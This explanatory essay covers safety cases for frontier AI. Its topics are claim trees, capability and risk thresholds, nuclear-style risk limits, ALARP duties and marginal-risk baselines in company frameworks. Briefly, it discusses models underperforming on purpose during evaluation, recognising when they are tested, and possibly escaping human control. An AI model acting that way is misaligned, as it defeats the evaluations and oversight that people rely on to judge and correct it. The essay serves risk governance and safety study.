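# Acceptable risk and agreed end states in safety cases for AI systems that keep changing

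## What a safety case claims, and why change undermines it

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to build a plant or release a product. A reviewer then checks it for flaws, and the people making the decision, such as a company board or a regulator, read the result. The formal practice began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*) and later spread to petrochemicals, railways, defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

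Before that, assurance in these industries mostly meant showing that a design followed the rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could obey every rule without assessing the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the system is considered unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend the method for AI but concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works. Most practitioners think it is effective, while critics think it creates false assurance.

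Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rose sharply in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced.

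The older industries, though, mostly certify things that don't change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that aircraft software is frozen at certification. An AI system keeps changing through fine-tuning, retraining, new data and new tools, and a business that builds on someone else's model may not be told when it changes.

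### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they illustrate each part with an imaginary chatbot.

The objectives define what "safe enough" means. For the chatbot, the objective is a yearly probability of mass-casualty events below a stated figure. An objective can also be comparative (a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a human driver), or it can use a stand-in for risk, such as a limit on what the model can do. In every case, the top claim has to be about outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and a model can pass through a good process and still be dangerous. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for much the same components: a precise claim about what "safe"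 means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. It also lists how to specify the top claim as an unsolved problem.

The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that should together imply it, and the evidence consists of observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, expert judgements and records of procedure. A reviewer therefore has to check separately whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence for them is sound.

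The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The imaginary chatbot has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free account can reach it over the internet, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope should also specify which changes the case already covers, which require a new one, and when the case expires. The example allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus additional training using over 10% of the original training compute. Once improvements exceed that buffer, the developer has to write a new case. The scope can also be limited to one stage of a model's life. OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so a case that meets them doesn't settle whether to release the model.

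### One system or the whole company

Most large AI developers also have a safety framework, which is easily mistaken for a safety case. A safety case concerns a single system, while a framework is company policy that covers every frontier model the company makes. The framework names the dangerous capabilities to test for and commits the company to safeguards when those capabilities reach certain levels. Examples include OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May, which explains how the company's practices line up with Californian and European law.

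A developer can use a safety case to show that a particular model complies with the framework, but Buhl and colleagues argue that compliance alone does not show the model is safe. Suppose the framework requires no extra safeguards below a certain capability level, and tests put the new model below it. The model complies, but to show that it is safe, someone must also argue that models below that level are safe enough to release in the way the developer intends. Frameworks often leave that argument implicit.

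### A small case as a claim tree

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a possible argument of this kind for hacking. It is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not do serious harm even with no safeguards. Its main branches are shown below.

- Top claim: deploying this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - The model poses no unacceptable risk through known kinds of attack.
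    - The chosen attackers and targets include the easiest routes to serious harm. (Evidence: outside threat research, external review.)
    - The model cannot lift a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical national infrastructure.
      - It scored below the apprentice line on puzzles about finding and exploiting software flaws. (Evidence: test results, independent review.)
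      - The puzzles and the line are a fair stand-in for real attacks. (Evidence: experiments with people of known skill, expert judgement.)
      - The testers drew out everything that such an attacker could get from the model. (Evidence: test logs, fine-tuning runs.)
  - The model poses no unacceptable risk through new kinds of attack. (Evidence: monitoring, a protocol for revising the case, an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.)

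The non-expert is someone like a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and a few weeks to spare, and the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The developer tests the weakest attackers first because a model that cannot help with the easy attacks probably cannot help with the hard ones either. This way, the developer avoids testing every attack anyone can imagine.

Much of the argument depends on replacing a claim about power grids with a claim about puzzles, because nobody can safely test a model on a real grid. The developer then has to defend that substitution. Goemans and colleagues include in the tree the ways in which a claim might fail, which they call "defeaters". One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick puzzles that the model happens to be bad at. The tree also treats every claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge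 as a limitation, since real developers will be surer of some claims than of others.

### Four changes, and what each one breaks

Say the developer makes this argument, the reviewers accept it, and the model goes on sale.

A model may later gain tools that it lacked during testing, such as a web browser or a program that lets it run commands and retry when they fail. The old scores remain accurate for the model as tested, but the developer can no longer claim that the tests drew out everything an attacker could get, because such tools can raise performance dramatically. If the developer adds the tools, the system has clearly left its stated scope and the case needs revising. But customers can add them too, and the claim can then become false without the developer noticing. Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards for AI agents to see which enhancements people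 are using, though they admit that someone who finds an effective one has reasons to keep it secret. As a fallback, they suggest setting the score threshold low enough that a rise in real-world performance does not immediately mean danger.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can also undermine the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A government might train the model on a private database of software flaws, for example, and evaluators without the database cannot find out what the model would then be able to do. A buffer measured in training compute gives limited reassurance, since a little training on excellent data may do more than a lot of training on mediocre data. When the developer does the fine-tuning, the existing test scores also become outdated, because they describe a version of the model that is no longer in service. However, training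 that removes a model's refusals does not weaken an inability argument, because that argument does not rely on refusals.

A developer can easily rerun the tests on a stronger successor, but if the new model scores above the apprentice line, the argument fails however careful the testing. The developer then needs to argue instead that controls hold the model back, or that the model reliably behaves well despite its capabilities. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that growing capabilities would force this change, and they warned that neither kind of argument had well-established methods behind it. AISI took a similar view at the time, holding that capability tests sufficed for existing models but that much more capable ones might need other arguments and evidence. OpenAI was in this position by August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold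 over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

A successor also reopens a question that could be set aside for the older model, which is whether it might underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Two years later, OpenAI's training guidelines recommended tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with set levels at which that recognition blocks progress, The Indian Express reported.

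New attackers can undermine a safety case even when the model hasn't changed. A criminal group might take up a method missing from the developer's list of attacks, or someone might find an attack that needs less skill than any the developer tested. The test scores would still be accurate, but they wouldn't cover the new attack, and the claim that the list includes the easiest routes to harm would be false. The list was already hard to draw up because some attack methods are kept secret for national security reasons.

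If the attack is of an entirely new kind, the safety case depends entirely on the tree's last branch, which covers monitoring and two protocols. The template lists two weaknesses in this branch. Harm may occur faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product from the market. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take the model offline because other people hold copies. Feakins and colleagues also object that the evidence sits directly beneath the claim about new attacks, with no argument in between. The objection is fair, because the branch never explains why having a revision protocol would keep the risk from new attacks acceptable.

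They object more broadly to arguing for safety after training. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions people made throughout its development, they write, and tests are only one step in showing that it is safe. A case that rests on having looked and found nothing wrong has little other evidence of safety when the system changes. Buhl and colleagues also describe a safety case as a living document that a developer starts during design and keeps updating after release, although their cyber example is less thorough than this advice calls for.

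### Criterion, threshold and end state

Anyone who revises a safety case has to know which parts of it may change. That is hard to discuss while people use "acceptable level" to mean three different things.

An acceptance criterion is the test for whether a risk is acceptable for a particular decision. OpenAI's November account gives a loose one, which applies to one model and one decision at a time. Before a model moves from research to use by employees, or from employees to the public, a safety review assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for that model's capabilities and access.

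Other thresholds are triggers, which set when people must act. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development as well. The August finding about Astra was a trigger of this kind, since it led OpenAI to extend live monitoring to all of the model's work with tools. Some triggers are much smaller. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's teams should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the September guidelines, says that a newly found problem that might invalidate the safety case must trigger a plan to pause every related training run.

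Knowing which side of a threshold a system falls on is not enough to prove whether its risk is acceptable. The apprentice line in the cyber tree shows how easily a threshold can be confused with a judgement about risk. The line is a limit on capability, but in the argument it stands in for "no unacceptable cyber risk", and it can do so only while the claims around it hold.

An end state is the condition that people want a series of decisions to reach or preserve. Ten models in a row could each pass the same acceptance criterion and still lead to a condition that nobody would have agreed to at the start, because testing each model separately doesn't measure their combined effect. "End state" has no settled meaning in the literature on AI safety cases. It can mean a level of residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) that every new model must preserve, a limit on capability, or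 a condition of human control and institutions in which people can still correct or stop the systems they have built.

Low residual risk and human control don't always go together, as a November 2026 proposal from OpenAI shows. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and said they would sooner never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Their reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Residual risk, at least as a count of accidents and attacks, might then look low while humans were losing control. The proposed limits can also rise as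 safeguards improve and human capabilities grow, so in this plan they are a means of protecting human control.

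## Fixed limits on total risk

One way to keep a series of revisions from drifting is to fix a limit on total risk. The limit might be, for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, across all of a developer's models, of an event that kills many people. New models, safeguards and evidence change the developer's estimate of the risk, but not the limit it is compared with. The limit then serves as both an acceptance criterion for each decision and an end state.

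The argument for a fixed limit is that the people exposed bear the total risk from whatever is in service, however little the newest model adds to it. Under such a limit, a developer has to notice when small increases add up, because each release uses up some of the risk still allowed.

A limit on harm also stays useful over time because it does not refer to the technology. "No more than 1 in 10,000 a year" means the same thing after customers give a model new tools or a criminal group takes up a new method, whereas an old test score may not. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that such limits let regulators avoid prescribing safety measures that soon go out of date. The developer chooses how to meet the limit and has a reason to look for cheaper and better ways of doing so.

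It also matters that people choose the limit before they see the risk estimate, because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) place the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. They also find that emerging safety practice in frontier AI often departs from established frameworks.

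Finally, a developer can use the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, to compare different dangers. Without that comparison, a developer that sets one capability limit for hacking and another for biology may unintentionally accept far more risk from hacking than from biology.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define those thresholds by capability, safeguards or deployment setting as well as by risk. In 2025, researchers advising on how to carry out the promise recommended that companies aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones, because data are scarce and models change quickly. The researchers also prioritized preventing intolerable outcomes over limiting the damage afterwards. Their proposals cover eight kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction,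 cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

Deaths from a biological attack and deaths from a cyberattack can be added into one total, but discrimination is hard to include. A fixed limit on total risk therefore suits countable events, and other harms need their own measures. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with deaths because they are relatively easy to measure, but warn against neglecting other harms.

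### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In one of their examples, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers extra safety measures when a model reaches it.

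Risk depends on a model's capability but also, among other things, on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. If more criminal groups started using AI, the risk could therefore grow while the apprentice line in the cyber safety case described earlier stayed the same.

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving the capability threshold from the risk threshold. The developer first sets the risk threshold, then builds a risk model that maps how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm. It starts with a few important scenarios because nobody can map them all. The developer then uses the risk model to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

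Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help. Ten groups a year attempt one, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the safeguards. With help from a weaker model, a group that gets through succeeds 1 time in a million, which gives a yearly risk of

10 × 1/10 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

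That is well under the limit. With help from a stronger model, the group succeeds 1 time in 10,000, and the yearly risk rises to 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit. The capability threshold therefore belongs somewhere between the two models. To meet the limit, the developer has to cut the chance of getting past the safeguards from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 before releasing the stronger model. If the number of groups later doubles, the stronger model is over the limit again, although neither the model nor its safeguards has changed. The developer then has to tighten the safeguards or lower the capability threshold.

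In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that harm was. Thresholds that ignore likelihood can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or defenders may be ready for them.

Despite all this, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether a model goes ahead, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. If an estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the company might still have to run further tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

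This division of labour is reasonable, but it gives up part of what made a fixed limit attractive. On their account, a company that finds one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk may still leave the threshold unchanged, either because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Both reasons can be sound, but a company under commercial pressure would give them too, so somebody outside the company needs to check any use of the exception.

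When decisions depend on a risk limit, companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors so that none of them controls the result. For a biological attack, separate people would judge how much the model helps with conceiving, acquiring, magnifying, formulating and releasing the weapon. Regulators could also check the company's figures or produce their own.

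### What the British nuclear figures measure

British nuclear regulation is the best-known example of using fixed figures in safety cases. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sort risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and ONR would rule out the activity unless there were exceptional reasons to allow it. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Risks in the middle band are tolerable provided that the operator has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

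For a member of the public, the upper line is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower line is 1 in 1,000,000. For workers, the lower line is the same but the upper line is 1 in 1,000.

Koessler and colleagues give the figures for the public as a risk of death "per plant-year", which leaves it unclear whose death and from what. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020) is more exact. The figures in its target for accidents are the yearly chance that one person off the site dies from radiation because of an accident anywhere on the site. The analyst adds up the risks from every facility there and uses the hypothetical neighbour who is worst placed, allowing for distance and wind. So 1 in 10,000 is that person's yearly risk, not the chance of a meltdown or the chance that anyone at all dies.

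ONR has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more, either immediately or through later cancers. The two lines for this target are ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

Anyone applying these numbers to AI has to distinguish the target for individual risk from the target for large accidents. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1% of humanity. Each person's risk of death is then 1 in 100,000 a year, well inside the tolerable band for individuals. But with eight billion people, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year, and the disaster's probability is 100 times the upper limit for an accident that kills 100. A limit on individual risk alone would miss what worries people most about AI risk, which is that so many could die together. The chatbot example from Buhl and colleagues, which limits the yearly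 probability of mass-casualty events, is closer to ONR's target for large accidents than to the 1 in 10,000 limit for individuals.

### A duty as well as a limit

ONR's figures, including the upper line, are guides for inspectors, apart from some legal limits on radiation dose. The regulator renamed the line from "Basic Safety Limit" to "Basic Safety Level" in its 2006 revision, according to the consultancy Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*. ONR expects new plants to meet it. An older plant above the line may keep running only if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should also look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and should consider shutting the plant down or restricting what it does.

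A widely used AI model whose risk has gradually risen is in much the same position as an old plant. Its developer would probably ask for the same patience, and whoever sets a fixed limit for AI would need to decide in advance how much to grant.

The ALARP duty can require operators to reduce risk further than the lines do. An operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the higher the risk, the greater the disproportion the operator has to show. This duty applies at every level of risk, although summaries often confine it to the middle band. Below the lower line, the regulator stops paying attention, but the operator still has to make a very safe plant safer if it can do so cheaply.

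A fixed limit on its own can become an allowance. An AI developer whose models pose a hundredth of the permitted risk could drop safeguards, or skip new ones, until it reached the limit, and still comply. Under a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), it would have to justify each safeguard it left out. Koessler and colleagues note the standard complaints that ALARP is vague, makes people too risk-averse and stifles innovation. ALARP may also be harder to apply to frontier AI than to nuclear power, because a nuclear operator starts by showing that it meets established good practice in engineering and management, and frontier AI has much less established practice.

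ONR also tells its inspectors not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to bring a number just under a target, since a slight change in an estimate doesn't make a plant safer. Inspectors should take a pessimistic view of a result that only just meets the target. Cost-benefit analysis may support an ALARP argument but can't be the only basis for it. Operators use the numbers as one part of their argument. For example, EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR reactor compares the plant's estimated risks with the lower line to support its ALARP case.

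Some of these fixed figures are also being revised. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 but renames the lower figure a "regulatory focus level". ONR (2026) explains that the new name shows where inspectors should direct their attention and that operators should not treat the level as a target. The draft also raises several of the radiation doses below which inspectors give little further attention. For people living near a site, the figure for normal operation rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

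Further changes may follow. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an overly conservative culture for disproportionate decisions and called on the government to define tolerable risk nationally. The government then told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. It also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. When the consultation opened in July, ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings.

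So the two headline numbers can stay the same while other parts of the framework change, and those parts strongly affect how much safety the numbers provide. Besides the figure, a fixed limit for AI would have to state which harms the estimate includes, what period it covers, and how cautiously analysts should treat uncertainty.

### Limits in other industries

Other industries also have fixed limits on risk, and people who want strict rules for AI often cite them. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that compiles such limits, argues that society tolerates far less risk from a skyscraper than many people seem willing to accept from superintelligence, even though a skyscraper can't kill everyone. The post is a secondary source, so its figures are best read as a guide to the overall pattern. The limits below are a selection.

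| Activity | What the limit refers to | Upper limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US passenger aircraft | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
| US rocket launches | Explosive debris, toxic release and blast, combined | 1 in 10,000 per launch | Koessler and colleagues |
| British nuclear sites | Death of the most exposed neighbour from accidents | 1 in 10,000 a year | ONR |
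| British nuclear sites | Accidents that kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | ONR |
| Reactors in France and Russia | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 100,000 a year | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |
| Impurities in medicines | Extra cancer risk for one person | 1 in 100,000 per lifetime | *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* |

Limits usually tighten as the stakes rise, which supports the post's argument. The American building standard it cites allows a yearly chance of one class of failure of about 1 in 8,000 for sheds and temporary structures, but only 1 in 200,000 for hospitals.

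But existing limits vary too widely to suggest a particular figure for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference, depending on the industry and country. People could therefore find a precedent for a lax limit on AI nearly as easily as for a strict one. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, and few have worked out systematically how much risk an activity's benefits would justify.

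The units can also mislead. A limit on each unit of activity lets the total risk grow with the activity, even if the limit sounds close to zero, as one in a billion per flight-hour does. Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and just meet that limit for a single type of failure. Together they fly 30 million hours, so the yearly chance of that failure somewhere in the fleet is about 3%.

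### Sharing one limit among many models

The same thing happens if every AI model gets its own limit. Consider an illustration in which a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty event from all its models together and plans to have 20 releases in service. (That is ten times looser than ONR's upper line for an accident with 100 deaths, and serves here only because the arithmetic is easy.) If the developer shares the limit equally, each release gets

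1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 5 in 1,000,000 a year.

If the developer instead applies the full limit of 1 in 10,000 to each release, all 20 safety cases can succeed and the total risk can still reach 1 in 500, which is twenty times the limit.

Adding up the shares does not understate the total risk even when the models' failures are connected, say because they all rely on the same misuse filter, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The sum is too low, however, if the models are more dangerous together than apart. For example, an attacker might plan with one model and write code with another, and neither safety case would include the combination unless somebody had looked for it.

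The space and nuclear industries have both added up risks in this way. American rocket launches once had three limits of 30 in a million, one each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. This simplified licensing and left the total about the same, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million. ONR describes nuclear sites that give each facility a quota of risk, and it wants inspectors to compare the sum of the quotas with the site's target. ONR also has separate accident targets for single facilities. A facility that just met them would pose a risk of about 1 in 100,000 to the most exposed neighbour, a tenth of what the whole site may pose.

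The number of facilities on a nuclear site is known, but an AI developer has to guess how many models it will release and how long each will stay in use. If it has divided its risk limit among twenty models and then builds another, it can retire an old model, tighten the safeguards on the others, or not release the new one. It can't reclaim the share of the limit assigned to a model whose weights it has published. If five developers each adopt a limit of 1 in 10,000, the public faces a risk of up to 1 in 2,000, so a limit on total risk works only when someone has the authority to divide it up.

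People also have to agree on which harms count toward the limit. AI models, like electricity, have many uses, and some object that a developer can't foresee or answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already handles this problem, because contributing to a harm doesn't by itself make someone liable for it. Regulators could count attacks carried out with a model but not indirect effects such as job losses. The period the limit covers matters too. A yearly limit fits the business calendar, but a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, and its attack would fall outside a twelve-month estimate.

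### How long a margin lasts

A fixed limit also behaves differently when risk grows. Suppose a developer's risk starts at 1 in 1,000,000 a year under a limit of 1 in 10,000. It has a hundredfold margin, which happens to be the full width of ONR's tolerable band for the public. Now suppose the risk doubles every four months. The time until the margin runs out is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the margin:

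4 months × log₂(100) = 4 × 6.64 ≈ 27 months.

If the risk doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, and passes the limit in the third month of the third year. The four-month doubling time is an illustrative assumption. Nobody has measured how fast the risk from AI grows, and a doubled score on a capability test doesn't necessarily mean the danger has doubled.

A model that starts ten times safer, with a thousandfold margin, crosses the limit only about 13 months later. Sharing the limit among models brings the crossing forward. A model with a share of 5 in 1,000,000 and a starting risk of 1 in 1,000,000 has a fivefold margin, which it uses up in just over nine months.

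To keep total risk constant, the developer would have to improve its safeguards enough every four months to halve the risk that would otherwise remain, for as long as the growth continued. With only a fixed limit, it could delay these improvements for two years and then have to reduce risk very sharply. An ALARP duty would require it to adopt affordable safeguards from the start, which is another reason to combine the duty with the limit.

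A limit on total risk also has to hold during short periods of higher risk. Nuclear operators sometimes argue that such a period is acceptable because it is brief or because the yearly average stays low. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats neither argument as sufficient and expects protection that matches the risk at the time. An AI developer that released a model before its safeguards were ready could make the same arguments, and a limit stated only as a yearly average would allow the release if the average stayed low enough.

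### Benefits and defensive uses

Many people object to fixed limits because the limits don't account for a model's benefits. A model that speeds up vaccine research and a model that writes advertisements would both pass or both fail if they carried the same risk. The objection is stronger when a model has defensive uses. A model that finds software flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them, so a limit on attacks made with the model could block a release that would make people safer overall.

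Koessler and colleagues would have people consider benefits when they choose the limit, so that a more valuable activity can have a higher one. Risks and benefits are then weighed once, publicly, and the company that hopes to sell the model can't reweigh them at every release. Maritime regulators have tried to do this weighing systematically. They calculated how much benefit aviation delivers for each death that society tolerates from it, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI because many of the benefits, such as basic scientific advances, don't appear in a company's accounts.

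A single limit still doesn't allow more risk for an unusually useful model. Dividing the limit among models partly fixes this, because whoever divides it could give the vaccine model a larger share than the advertising model.

Defensive uses need different treatment because they change the risk itself. Suppose the yearly chance of a ruinous attack on a power grid is 10 in 10,000. Attackers using a new model would add 2 in 10,000, while defenders using it to repair flaws would remove 3. Under a limit on harm done with the model, only the added 2 counts. If the limit applies to total risk instead, the model gets credit for lowering the total from 10 to 9. But a limit on the total also makes the developer answerable for attacks its models had nothing to do with, which is why Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the risk that AI adds where the danger already existed.

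The defensive credit should come with conditions. An attacker can use a new flaw on the day the model finds it, but a power company may need months to install the repair, so risk can rise before it falls even when the yearly total looks acceptable. Developers also have an incentive to overstate how much their models will help defenders. It would be safer to count repairs that people have made than repairs the model makes possible, and to let the credit offset only risks in the same field, because patching a power grid does not protect anyone from a pathogen.

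## Limits measured against a baseline

A fixed limit on total risk holds a developer to the same figure whatever other companies do. Many developers prefer to ask how much worse their model would make things. The answer is the model's marginal risk, meaning the difference between the risk with the model in service and the risk in some comparison situation, called the baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline.

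Whether a model passes often depends on the baseline, which can be a world without AI or today's world, including every rival model already on sale.

### Why judge a model by what it adds

Suppose 100 criminals would each use a new model to plan an attack, and a rival already sells an equally capable one. If the developer withholds its model, perhaps 95 of the criminals switch to the rival's and 5 give up. Counting the attacks planned with the new model gives 100, but withholding it prevents only 5. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) criticize the way companies use this reasoning, but they grant that it has intuitive force. A company may fairly ask why it should pay for protections that don't make the world noticeably safer.

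Restraint can even make things worse. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1% if a careful company leads the field and 3% if a careless one does. If each is equally likely to lead, the average risk is 2%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 3%, so staying in the race lowers it by one percentage point. This argument is serious, but it relies on the company's own opinion that it is the careful one, and it assumes that the race itself does no harm. If competition makes both companies less careful and raises the risk under each by half, the average is 3%, the same as if the careful company had dropped out.

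Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability. But researchers can often compare what people achieve with and without a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review, then works out how much the models add. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. These organisations often can't find out how many mistakes either system makes, because the outcomes arrive late or never, but they can still compare the two.

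Koessler and colleagues usually favour marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but they want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a model escaping human control, the risk without AI is zero, so marginal risk equals total risk and the developer still needs a fixed limit.

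### One model, four baselines

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of a certain kind of attack is 44 in a million per year once a new model is in service. The table shows how much of that chance the model adds, depending on what the developer includes in the baseline.

| What exists at the baseline | Risk at the baseline (per million a year) | Risk the model adds |
|---|---|---|
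| No modern AI | 10 | 34 |
| Search engines and freely downloadable models | 30 | 14 |
| Those, plus the developer's last model | 38 | 6 |
| Those, plus a rival's comparable new model | 43 | 1 |

If the developer may add no more than 5 in a million, the model fails in the first three rows and passes in the last, even though the model and the danger to the public are the same in every row.

All four kinds of comparison are in use. Williams and colleagues also list a human baseline, in which evaluators compare a model with people doing the same task. This measures how skilled the model is but not how many people will have access to it. A model no better than an expert could still add a great deal of risk if it gave a million novices an expert's help.

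Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice of baseline to two types. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which type applies, so one company's "small increase" in risk may not be comparable with another's.

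*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to compare a model with standard tools such as internet search rather than with every other available model. Some widely copied models lack adequate safeguards, and including them in the comparison would make almost any new model look harmless.

### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to lower its requirements only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By May 2025 the conditions were much less strict. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one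 of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where a rival releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". The framework requires OpenAI to judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", to announce the change publicly, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other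 AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

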